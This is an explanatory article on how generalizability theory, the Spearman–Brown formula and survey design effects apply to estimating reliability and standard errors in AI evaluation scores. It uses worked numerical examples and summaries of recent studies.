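# Generalizability theory and the Spearman–Brown formula in AI evaluation

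## What makes an AI evaluation score vary

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores the results. Developers usually report a single number, which changes when someone reruns the evaluation slightly differently. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities with tests, deals with the same problem in exams, and two of its tools are now used in work on AI. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging repeated measurements improves a score's reliability. Generalizability theory covers several sources of error at once and estimates how much each contributes.

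Suppose a model passes 30 of the 100 tasks in a test of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Its headline score is 30%, but it could have been different even if the model were no better or worse.

An AI evaluation score depends partly on which tasks are in the test. A task is one problem with its own criteria for success, such as a bug to fix or a flight to book. The 100 tasks in the test are a sample of a much larger set of possible problems, and the model might have scored higher on a different 100.

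A model's score also depends partly on luck. An attempt is one run of the model on one task. Attempts at the same task often end differently because a language model chooses its words partly at random, websites time out, and tools return errors. A given model therefore has a pass probability for each task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent with a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another.

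The score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. If the scaffold lets the model run its code before submitting it, the model may get some bug fixes right that it would get wrong with a simpler scaffold.

The prompt is the wording of the instructions. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, counts small additions such as "Let's think step by step" as prompt changes, along with a switch from multiple-choice to open answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is stricter and treats two prompts as variants only if they keep the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same, since otherwise they may not measure the same thing. It also counts a change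 of scaffold as a change of prompt. Varying the scaffold and the prompt separately takes more runs, but it shows which of them changed the score.

Last, a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, has to decide whether an attempt passed. A program that looks for the finished script in one folder will fail a correct script saved in another, and two language models can disagree over whether a summary is complete.

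Tasks, attempts, scaffolds, prompts and graders are the facets of this evaluation. A facet is any condition of measurement that could have been otherwise.

### The standard error of a score

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and a fraction p of the scores are passes, the variance is p(1 − p). For the agent test, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The variance of pass/fail scores is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25.

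The standard error is the typical distance between an average and the value it estimates. For n independent scores,

SE = √(variance / n),

which here gives √(0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 21% to 39%.

That interval is already wide, and it doesn't cover every source of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this calculation for language models, assuming that the tasks are a random draw from a larger, unseen population. Under that assumption, the interval accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn and in how each attempt went. It does not account for the effects of the scaffold, the prompt or the grader, because all 100 scores share the same ones. If an overly strict grader lowers the model's score by five points, expanding the test to 10,000 tasks could shrink the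 interval to less than a point either way, but the score would still be five points too low.

### Splitting the variance: four tasks

Even the two kinds of chance variation inside the interval behave differently, as a small invented example shows. A model has true pass probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 on four tasks, which make up the whole population of tasks. The mean is (0 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

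| Task | Pass probability p | Squared distance from the mean, (p − 0.5)² | Variance of one attempt, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.15625 | 0.09375 |

Some tasks are harder for this model than others, which produces a between-task variance of 0.15625. We divide by 4, rather than by 3 as for a sample, because the four tasks are the whole population. The within-task variance is 0.09375. It comes entirely from tasks B and C, where the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails; its result on A and D is the same on every attempt.

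The two parts add up to the total variance. If we pick one of the four tasks at random and run the model once, the chance of a pass is 0.5, so the variance of that single score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals 0.15625 + 0.09375. By the law of total variance, for any set of pass probabilities, the variance of a single score equals the variance of the p's plus the average of p(1 − p). Each part is a variance component, the part of the variance of single scores that comes from one source. Papers usually write a component as σ² with a subscript for the source. Here B can stand for the between-task component and W for the within-task component.

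Dividing B by the total gives the intraclass correlation:

ρ = B / (B + W) = 0.15625 / 0.25 = 0.625.

So 62.5% of the variance of single scores lies between tasks. This share is also the correlation between two scores on the same task. If the model attempts a randomly chosen task twice, both attempts pass with probability p², which averages (0 + 0.0625 + 0.5625 + 1) / 4 = 0.40625 over the four tasks. If the two results were independent, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference, 0.15625, is the covariance of the two scores, and dividing it by the variance of a single score, 0.25, gives 0.625.

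A model would also score 50% if it passed every task half the time (ρ = 0), or if it always passed two of the tasks and always failed the other two (ρ = 1).

The formula works for any grouping, so a reported ρ is hard to interpret without knowing what the groups were. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups attempts by task, as in the example, so a high value means that an agent tends to repeat its result on a given task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the groups are configurations of an agent, and a high value means that the configurations differ by more than run-to-run noise. That analysis has to subtract each task's mean before combining several tasks, because otherwise differences in task difficulty would be mistaken for differences between configurations.

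### What more attempts can and cannot do

If the evaluator runs each task k times and averages the scores, the within-task variance falls to W / k. The between-task variance stays the same, because repeating a task doesn't make it easier or harder. In the example, the variance of a task's average score falls from 0.25 with one attempt to 0.203 with two and 0.180 with four, and it can't fall below the between-task variance of 0.15625.

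The mean over a whole test follows the same pattern. For n randomly drawn tasks with k attempts at each,

variance of the mean = B / n + W / (n × k).

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding attempts per task shrinks only the one that contains W. Suppose an evaluation uses 100 tasks from a very large bank in which the four pass probabilities of the example are equally common. The standard error is 5.0 points with one attempt at each task, 4.2 with four, and 4.0 with unlimited attempts. Going from one attempt to four therefore gives most of the improvement that extra attempts can provide, but that improvement is small. Extra attempts would help much more if ρ were small, which is the practical reason for estimating B and W separately.

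### Random and fixed facets

The discussion so far assumes that the claim extends beyond the tasks in the test. A facet is random if the conditions used represent a larger set to which the claim extends, and fixed if the claim covers only the conditions used. In *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark, which treats tasks as fixed, and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions, which treats them as random.

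The difference is large even in the tiny example. If the model runs once on each of tasks A to D and the claim concerns those four tasks alone, only W contributes to the error, and the standard error of the mean is √(0.09375 / 4) ≈ 0.15. It falls towards zero as the number of attempts per task grows. If the four tasks are instead drawn at random from the large bank and the claim concerns the bank, B also contributes, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 4) = 0.25.

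Whether to treat a facet as fixed or random depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude, and the data cannot settle it. Messing treats tasks and prompts as random because he wants conclusions about all the tasks and wordings that an evaluator might have drawn. He treats the grader model as fixed because people choose a grader deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of graders. An evaluator who claims that any competent grader would have reached the same verdict is treating graders as random, even without saying so. Facets treated as random are often not randomly sampled. Evaluators do not pick scaffolds at random, for example, so treating scaffolds as random means assuming that the ones in the test resemble the ones in the claim.

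### Which thing the score describes

The object of measurement is what the score is meant to describe. In a school exam, it is the pupil. In an agent test, it could be the model alone or the model together with its scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab takes the combination as the default for agent benchmarks because search strategy, tool use and recovery from errors all depend partly on the scaffold.

The choice matters because of interactions. An interaction is variation that belongs to a combination and not to either of its members, such as a model doing unusually well in one scaffold. Here are invented pass rates for two models in two scaffolds:

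| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Model Y | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| Average | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The two models have the same average score, and scaffold 2 averages four points higher than scaffold 1. If the effects of model and scaffold were additive, both models would score 33% with scaffold 1 and 37% with scaffold 2. Each actual score differs from that prediction by three points. If we treat the four cells as the whole population, the variance components in squared percentage points are 0 for models, 4 for scaffolds (each scaffold's average is two points from the overall mean) and 9 for the interaction. They sum to 13, the variance of the four pass rates.

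A company that wants to deploy an agent should take model X in scaffold 2, since the interaction between model and scaffold is part of what it is paying for. A researcher who wants to know which model is better has no grounds for preferring either, but would have concluded that one was better after testing in only one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the fit between model and scaffold is signal when one selects a system and error when one ranks models.

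Tasks and models also interact. A model may have memorised a particular question, or may consistently fail on one kind of bug. Stanford AIMS Lab gives this as the statistical reason for repeated attempts, because a single attempt per task can't separate the interaction from random variation between attempts.

### Crossed and nested facets

Whether the components can be separated depends on how the evaluator arranged the test. Two facets are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from an American professional body for educational measurement, gives the example of a clinical exam in which the same two raters score every student at each of five stations. A facet is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other, as when each question in a reading test belongs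 to one passage. In AI evaluation, tasks are nested in benchmarks, and attempts are nested in combinations of model and task.

An agent test normally crosses models with tasks, meaning every model attempts the same 100 problems. If each model got its own 100 problems, tasks would be nested in models, and a model that drew hard problems would look weak. Task difficulty and the interaction between task and model would merge into one component, which no later analysis could separate. Similarly, when a test uses only one scaffold, the scaffold still affects the score, but nobody can estimate the size of that effect from the data.

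### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance of observed scores that comes from real differences between the objects of measurement:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error).

Suppose the true pass rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01), and each model's score has the standard error of 4.6 points from the agent test (an error variance of 0.0021). Reliability is then 0.01 / 0.0121 ≈ 0.83. If the same test compares models of nearly equal strength, whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the error variance stays the same but reliability drops to 0.0009 / 0.0030 = 0.30. Reliability therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the test. What counts as error also depends on whether the claim is about the models' scores or their order, because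 a difficult set of tasks lowers every model's score but may not change their order.

A highly reliable score can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab compares such a score to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

For single scores, reliability has the form of an intraclass correlation with models as the groups. It is easy to confuse with the ρ of 0.625 from the four tasks, which was calculated for one model, with tasks as the groups. When Mustahsan and colleagues call an intraclass correlation of 0.75 or more "good reliability", they mean that an agent's results on each task are repeatable. If every model always passed the same 50 tasks in a test and always failed the other 50, each model's ρ would be 1, but all the models would get the same score, so the test could not be used to distinguish between them.

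## The Spearman–Brown formula, 1910 to 1951

The Spearman–Brown formula comes from two papers published one after the other in a 1910 issue of the *British Journal of Psychology*. Charles Spearman and William Brown, who were not collaborators, each wrote one. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, Brown's paper came from his doctoral thesis, much of which attacked Spearman.

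Spearman wanted to know how strongly different mental abilities are correlated. Measurement error makes two tests correlate less strongly than the abilities behind them, and in 1904 he published a correction for this that requires the reliability of each test. One way to find that reliability is to split a test in two, for example into odd and even questions, and correlate people's scores on the two halves. But that correlation is the reliability of a test half as long, and the full test is more reliable. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the full test as 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.67.

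Brown (1910) gave his tests to London schoolchildren twice, about two weeks apart, and used the same expression to estimate the reliability of the two sittings combined. A correlation of 0.60 between sittings implied a combined reliability of 0.75, and a correlation of 0.75 implied 0.86. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, gave a more general version that covers a change from any test length to any other.

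### Deriving the formula

Suppose each score is the sum of a true part, which is the same every time we measure the same object, and an error, which varies. If B and W now stand for the variances of these two parts, the reliability of a single measurement is

ρ = B / (B + W).

As with repeated attempts at a task, averaging k measurements leaves B unchanged and reduces W to W / k, provided that the errors are independent and equally variable. The reliability of the average is therefore

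R_k = B / (B + W / k) = kB / (kB + W).

Dividing top and bottom by B + W turns B into ρ and W into 1 − ρ, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In the four-task example, where the objects are tasks and the measurements are one model's attempts at them, ρ was 0.625. With four attempts per task, the formula gives 2.5 / 2.875 ≈ 0.87, so about 87% of the variance in the tasks' four-attempt pass rates would come from real differences in how hard the tasks are for this model.

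Solving for k gives the number of measurements needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)).

For a target reliability of 0.95, k is (0.95 × 0.375) / (0.625 × 0.05) = 11.4, so the evaluator needs 12 attempts per task. A target of 0.90 requires 6 attempts and a target of 0.99 requires 60. The number of attempts rises steeply because averaging k measurements multiplies the ratio of true variance to error variance by k. That ratio is 1.67 for a single attempt, but it must be 19 for a reliability of 0.95 and 99 for 0.99.

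Psychologists soon began using the formula. A. R. Abelson's 1911 study of a set of mental tests may have been the first to use reliability coefficients to decide how many questions a test should have. In the 1920s, several groups changed the length of real tests, including a spelling test and an intelligence test, and compared the resulting reliabilities with the formula's predictions. Clauser and colleagues conclude that the results "left little doubt about the usefulness of the formula". In 1927, Remmers and colleagues showed that the formula also predicted how reliability changes with the number of people completing a rating scale.

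### From split halves to coefficient alpha

A test can be split in half in many ways, and different splits give different estimates of its reliability. A test of 20 questions has 92,378 possible splits into equal halves. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* describes how Kuder and Richardson set out to replace all these estimates with a single one. Their 1937 formula, KR20, uses the scores on individual questions directly, with each question marked right or wrong. They derived it by assuming that all pairs of questions correlate equally.

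In 1941, Cyril Hoyt reached the same coefficient through the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a table of scores among its rows, its columns and a remainder. Here is an invented table in which four models attempt the same three tasks once each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
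| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The squared distances of the 12 scores from the overall mean add up to 3. Differences between the models' means account for 1.67 of this and differences between the tasks' means for 0.50, which leaves a remainder of 0.83. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent comparisons behind it) gives a mean square. For models it is 1.67 / 3 = 0.556, and for the remainder it is 0.83 / 6 = 0.139. The mean square for models reflects both real differences and error, whereas the remainder reflects error alone. Hoyt's reliability is therefore

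(0.556 − 0.139) / 0.556 = 0.75.

Differences in task difficulty drop out because every model attempted the same tasks.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer. Each model has scores on three tasks, so the variance component for models is (0.556 − 0.139) / 3 = 0.139. The error variance of a single score is also 0.139, so the reliability of a one-task test is 0.5. With k = 3, the formula gives 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

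Lee Cronbach's 1951 paper brought these results together under the name coefficient alpha. For a test of n items,

α = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

In the table, the item variances are 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875, which sum to 0.625, and the variance of the models' total scores is 1.25. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 again. Unlike KR20, alpha also works for items with partial credit.

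Cronbach showed that alpha is the mean of all possible split-half coefficients, if the formula for each allows the halves to have unequal variances. He also interpreted alpha as the expected correlation between two tests whose items are randomly sampled from the same pool. This interpretation doesn't require the items to be alike.

### Averages of several ratings

The same algebra applies when the measurements are ratings and k is the number of raters. ICC(1) is the intraclass correlation of single ratings, and ICC(k) is the reliability of an average of k ratings. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that AI researchers often report ICC(1) for datasets that contain only averaged ratings, which makes the data look less reliable than they are.

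Their test case is WordSim-353, a benchmark of how well a system judges the similarity of two words. Thirteen people rated each of its 353 word pairs from 1 to 10, and users of the benchmark work with the mean. The reliability is 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the mean of 13, almost exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Wong and Paritosh also collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared the means directly, which gave a reliability of 0.940. When they estimated ICC(1) from only two ratings per pair in one of these sets, the formula's predictions still closely matched the observed reliabilities for up to 13 ratings.

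Wong and Paritosh report that two 2017 papers, by Warrens and by de Vet and colleagues, proved that ICC(k) and the Spearman–Brown prediction are equal in expectation. Warrens found one exception, a model with fixed raters who may each react differently to particular items. The result also applies only to the mean of the ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for the reliability of a pass-or-fail verdict decided by majority vote.

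### Whether new measurements must match the old ones

The formula predicts the effect of additional measurements before anyone makes them, so it has to assume that they will behave much like the existing ones. This assumption should hold for ten more attempts at a task with the same model and settings, but it may not hold for ten more tasks written by a different author.

The Spearman–Brown formula traditionally requires parallel items, which have identical true scores and equal error variances. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, calls this requirement "usually not realistic". The formula still holds if one item is harder than another by the same amount for everyone, because adding a constant to an item's scores doesn't affect reliability. But real items also differ in what they measure and in how much error they contain. Truman Kelley, who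 did much to develop reliability theory after Spearman, objected to the Kuder–Richardson formulas in 1942 because he considered them valid only for tests whose items share a single common factor.

Frederic Lord in 1955, and later Cronbach and his colleagues, replied that the items need not be parallel if they are a random sample from a large pool. Their argument relies on the measurements being exchangeable, which means that any n of them have the same joint distribution as any other n. The first and second questions drawn at random from a pool are exchangeable because either draw could have produced either question, whereas a specific hard question and a specific easy question are not. Ellis cites a 1976 theorem by Zimmerman which implies that the correlation between two randomly drawn tests of the same length follows the Spearman–Brown formula exactly.

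That correlation is taken over all the tests that could have been drawn, but a test maker has only one of them. Ellis gives the example of a pool with three kinds of item, with error variances of 3, 6 and 9 and a true variance of 1. A one-item test has a reliability of 0.25, 0.14 or 0.10, depending on the kind of item. A three-item test has a reliability of 0.50 if all its items are of the best kind and 0.25 if they are all of the worst. Going from one item to three raises the median reliability from 0.14 to 0.33, as the formula predicts. It raises the mean reliability from 0.164 to 0.34, slightly less than the predicted 0.37.

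These differences shrink as tests get longer. In 2024, Ellis and Sijtsma proved in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* that the reliability of a randomly drawn test approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test grows. Their theorem assumes that items are drawn at random from an infinite pool, that errors are uncorrelated, that variances are finite, and that people differ in their average true score over the whole pool. The items need not be parallel, and they can measure any number of distinct abilities (dimensions).

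The proof relies on the law of large numbers. As the test gets longer, a person's average true score on its items approaches their average over the whole pool, and the items' average error variance approaches the pool's average. The error variance of the test score then shrinks in proportion to 1 / n, as in the derivation of the formula.

The Spearman–Brown formula can overestimate reliability when it extrapolates from short tests. Ellis and Sijtsma simulated pools of 1,000 items and drew random tests of up to 50 items from them. When they used the average reliability of shorter tests to predict that of longer ones, the prediction was at most 0.02 too high for pools that measured one ability, and up to 0.12 too high for pools that measured five. A short test drawn from a mixed pool usually overrepresents some of the abilities, which spreads people's true scores further apart. This extra spread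 disappears as items are added and the mix evens out.

Predictions for individual tests also vary. When Ellis and Sijtsma used 20-item tests from one-ability pools to predict the reliability of 50-item versions, the average error was 0.02, but the largest was 0.43. An AI benchmark that mixes coding, web browsing and arithmetic resembles the five-ability pools more than the one-ability pools, so a reliability prediction from a small pilot version is likely to be too high.

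Ellis and Sijtsma use "item" for any component of a measurement, including a rater or a moment in time. Their result therefore also covers raters drawn at random from a population, as long as the raters' errors are uncorrelated.

### Errors that all the measurements share

Neither random sampling of items nor a large number of them guarantees uncorrelated errors. Brown had raised a similar objection to Spearman's 1904 correction, arguing that errors in mental tests are not really random. According to Traub, Spearman answered that an investigator who finds correlated errors should design a better experiment. If a child is ill on the day of two tests, for example, the illness lowers both scores, and the remedy is to give the tests on different days.

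Shared errors make the formula's predictions too high. Suppose a panel of graders, human or AI, scores a set of summaries, and every grader favours longer ones. Of the variance in a single grader's scores, let 50 units come from the quality of the summaries, 20 from the shared preference for length and 30 from errors that are independent between graders. Any two graders agree on both quality and length, so their scores correlate at (50 + 20) / 100 = 0.70. An evaluator who takes 0.70 as the reliability of one grader would predict, for the average of ten,

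(10 × 0.70) / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 0.96.

Averaging ten graders reduces the independent error from 30 units to 3 but does not change the 20 units of shared error. The average therefore has a reliability of 50 / (50 + 20 + 3) ≈ 0.68 as a measure of quality. With an unlimited number of graders, the reliability would rise only to 50 / 70 ≈ 0.71.

0.96 is still a correct prediction of how closely the panel would agree with a second panel of ten that had the same preference. The scores alone can't show that the two panels agree partly because of length. To detect this, the evaluator needs a measurement without the shared error, such as scores from graders who compare summaries of equal length.

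## Why Spearman–Brown and the design effect are the same algebra

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of pass rates computed from a few attempts per task. In the four-task example, four attempts per task give a reliability of 0.87. Most evaluators care more about the model's mean score over all the tasks, and they need to know how precise that mean is when attempts are grouped by task. Survey statisticians handle this problem with a formula called the design effect, which uses the same quantities.

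### The design effect

Survey organisations often save on travel by interviewing several people in each of a few neighbourhoods. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 interviews in 100 neighbourhoods reveal less about a country than 1,000 interviews with people picked at random from all over it. In his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, Leslie Kish defined the design effect as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of equal size k, it is

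D = 1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies Kish's formula to texts grouped by the person who wrote them, and notes that the average group size is a reasonable substitute for k when groups differ in size. Grouping multiplies the standard error by √D. Dividing the number of observations by D gives the effective sample size.

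Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with ρ = 0.1, where the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. With groups of 25, 100 observations provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

An evaluator planning a study can multiply the number of independent judgments needed by D to find how many to collect. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that if people prefer one model to another 56% of the time, a study needs about 731 independent judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. If the judgments come in groups of ten per prompt and ρ is 0.1, D is 1.9 and the study needs about 1,390.

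In an AI evaluation, tasks take the place of neighbourhoods and attempts take the place of residents. Let B and W again be the between-task and within-task variances, and let V = B + W be the variance of a single score. Then B = ρV and W = (1 − ρ)V, so for n random tasks with k attempts each,

variance of the mean = B / n + W / (nk) = ρV / n + (1 − ρ)V / (nk) = (V / (nk)) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The factor V / (nk) is the variance that nk independent attempts would give if each were at a freshly drawn task, and the other factor is D.

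### The identity

The denominator of the Spearman–Brown formula, R_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), is also D. Therefore

R_k = kρ / D.

Rearranging this gives k / D = R_k / ρ, so the effective sample size of n tasks with k attempts each is

nk / D = nR_k / ρ.

The variance of the mean is V divided by the effective sample size. Since ρV = B,

variance of the mean = ρV / (nR_k) = B / (nR_k).

In the four-task example, B is 0.15625, W is 0.09375, V is 0.25 and ρ is 0.625. With four attempts per task, D = 1 + 3 × 0.625 = 2.875 and R = 2.5 / 2.875 = 0.870. If the tasks are a random draw from a large bank, both routes lead to the same results:

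| Quantity | Using the design effect | Using reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 16 / 2.875 = 5.57 | 4 × 0.870 / 0.625 = 5.57 |
| Variance of the mean | 0.25 / 5.57 = 0.0449 | 0.15625 / (4 × 0.870) = 0.0449 |

Adding the two components also gives 0.0449, because B / n is 0.03906 and W / (nk) is 0.00586. The 16 attempts therefore give only as much precision as 5.57 attempts, each at a separately drawn task.

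### How much further attempts can add

With k attempts per task, the variance of the mean is B / (nR_k). As the number of attempts per task grows, the reliability approaches 1 and the variance approaches B / n, which is R_k times its current value. More attempts can therefore cut the variance by at most the fraction 1 − R_k.

In the example, the variance would fall by 13%, from 0.0449 to 0.0391, and the standard error would fall from 21.2 percentage points to 19.8. The effective sample size would rise from 5.57 to its maximum of n / ρ = 6.4.

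In a test with 100 tasks like these and four attempts at each, adding 15 tasks with four attempts each would give the same precision as unlimited further attempts at the original 100. The better choice also depends on what tasks and attempts cost.

To apply this rule, an evaluator needs an estimate of ρ, which requires at least two attempts at some of the tasks.

### Two readings of task differences

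Differences between tasks count as signal in reliability and as error in the design effect. An evaluator who wants to find out which tasks a model can do is measuring those differences, and the variation between attempts is error. If the evaluator instead wants the model's mean over a population of tasks, the differences are error too, because a different draw of tasks would have given a different mean.

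The table below shows the effect for an invented test of 100 tasks with four attempts at each. The model's mean pass rate is 50% in every row.

| ρ | Reliability of the tasks' pass rates | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of the mean | Most that further attempts could cut the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 250 | 3.2 points | 50% |
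| 0.625 | 0.87 | 2.875 | 139 | 4.2 points | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 5.0 points | 0% |

When ρ is 0, the model has the same chance of passing every task. The pass rates of individual tasks then differ only by luck, so their reliability is 0, but every attempt is as informative about the mean as an attempt at a new task. When ρ is 1, one attempt is enough to determine a task's pass rate, and the other three add no information. So when task scores are highly reliable, more attempts at the same tasks add almost no information about the mean.

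This matters for reports that present a high ρ as good news. Mustahsan and colleagues, who use ρ to measure an agent's consistency, point out that it also depends on the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose we add four tasks to the four in the example, two that the model always passes and two that it always fails. Its behavior on the original tasks and its mean of 50% don't change, but ρ rises from 0.625 to 0.81. To compare the consistency of two agents, an evaluator should test both on the same tasks and look at W as well as ρ.

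In 1951, the psychologist Robert Ebel argued that people who base decisions on average ratings should report the reliability of the averages. Wong and Paritosh quote him when they argue for ICC(k). By the same principle, an evaluator who bases a decision on a model's mean score across tasks should report the standard error of that mean, since the reliability of each task's pass rate doesn't measure how precise the mean is.

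### The same link in multilevel modelling

Researchers who study classrooms or workplaces use multilevel models, which separate variation between groups from variation within them. Their ICC(1) is ρ. Bliese's statistics software documentation, *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient 2 or ICC(2) from an aov model*, defines ICC(2) as the reliability of the group means. With k people in each group, ICC(2) is R_k.

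*Studying the Reliability of Group-Level Measures with Implications for Statistical Power* (Raudenbush, Martinez and colleagues, 2011) connects this reliability to the precision of a mean. Its example is an experiment that assigns some classrooms to a teacher-training programme and has observers rate teaching quality in every classroom. Raters disagree and lessons vary, so each classroom's average rating contains error. In the paper's formula for the precision of the programme's estimated effect, the number of classrooms C appears only as reliability × C. A reliability of 0.5 therefore reduces precision as much as losing half the classrooms.

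This is the same identity, with classrooms in place of tasks. The variance of the mean is B / (nR_k), so n tasks with reliability R_k estimate the mean as precisely as nR_k tasks whose pass probabilities the evaluator knows exactly. In the example, the four tasks are equivalent to 3.48 such tasks.

Unreliable group scores can greatly reduce a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Raudenbush and colleagues give the example of a trial in 15 schools with six classrooms each, where the programme improves teaching by 0.75 standard deviations of true classroom quality. The trial has a 93% chance of detecting this effect if the ratings are perfectly reliable, but only 39% if their reliability is 0.25. More ratings per classroom would help a great deal when reliability is 0.25, but hardly at all when it is already 0.95.

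### Two intraclass correlations

On a leaderboard that ranks many models by mean score, the intraclass correlation is usually much smaller when scores are grouped by model than when a single model's attempts are grouped by task.

Suppose each model on a leaderboard attempts its own random sample of tasks, once per task. The variance of single scores is 0.25, of which 0.0125 is between models, 0.15 is between tasks for the same model, and 0.0875 is between attempts at the same task. Within one model, the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.15 / 0.2375 = 0.63. Across the leaderboard, the correlation between scores on different tasks by the same model is 0.0125 / 0.25 = 0.05.

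A ρ of 0.05 looks hopeless, but the Spearman–Brown formula shows how quickly averaging over tasks helps. The reliability of the models' mean scores is

(50 × 0.05) / (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 0.72

with 50 tasks, and 0.84 with 100. With 50 tasks and unlimited attempts at each, it would be 0.81, so doubling the number of tasks is better than any number of repeats. Reliability is higher than these figures if all the models attempt the same tasks, as they do on most leaderboards.

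Mixing up the two correlations leads to large errors. Using 0.63 instead of 0.05 in the Spearman–Brown formula for 50 tasks gives a leaderboard reliability of 0.99 instead of 0.72. Using 0.05 instead of 0.63 to calculate the design effect of four attempts per task gives 1.15 instead of 2.9, which makes the standard error 37% too small.

### Design effects in AI experiments

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested whether AI models correct a program better when each requested change comes with the line of code it concerns. Seven models worked on 36 tasks. Each model attempted every task 13 times with a plain list of changes and 13 times with comments attached to the code, which gave 468 pairs of attempts per model. Here ρ is the share of the variance in within-pair differences that lies between tasks.

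For the correctness of qwen3-coder's answers, the correlation ρ reached 0.95 and the design effect was 12.4, so its 468 pairs were equivalent to about 38 independent ones. A single pair per task would have provided 36. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, ρ was 0.78 and the design effect was 10.3, so 468 pairs were equivalent to about 45 independent ones. By the same formula, three pairs per task would have been equivalent to 42.

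The correlation for qwen3-coder was so high because the benefit of the attached comments depended on the file. The comments did not change the model's share of correct attempts on files of up to 100 lines, but raised it by 83 percentage points on files of 500 to 1,000 lines. Thirteen repeats measure the benefit for each file very well, but the estimate of the average benefit over all files of this kind still depends on which 36 files Lamberti used.

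Lamberti originally planned the number of pairs as if they were independent, and later replaced the first analysis with one that averages the attempts at each task and compares the 36 averages. Even 36 may overstate the number of independent tasks, because a program generated them from shared templates. Lamberti acknowledges that tasks of similar length are closely related, which would make the new tests somewhat optimistic too.

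Repeated ratings from the same grader are also correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched the reference answers, asking each model ten times per answer. They calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that it reflects a grader's tendency to repeat the same verdict on answers of equal merit. On the easier part of the benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

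The effective number of ratings for a single answer cannot exceed 1 / ρ. For the grader with the lowest correlation under the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89, and unlimited ratings would raise it to 1.99. The figures for twenty and unlimited ratings are extrapolations, since Zhang and Martinez collected only ten ratings per answer. They also fitted a common statistical model that treats the ratings as independent. Its 95% intervals for how often a grader accepts wrong answers excluded the value based on human labels in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and dataset.

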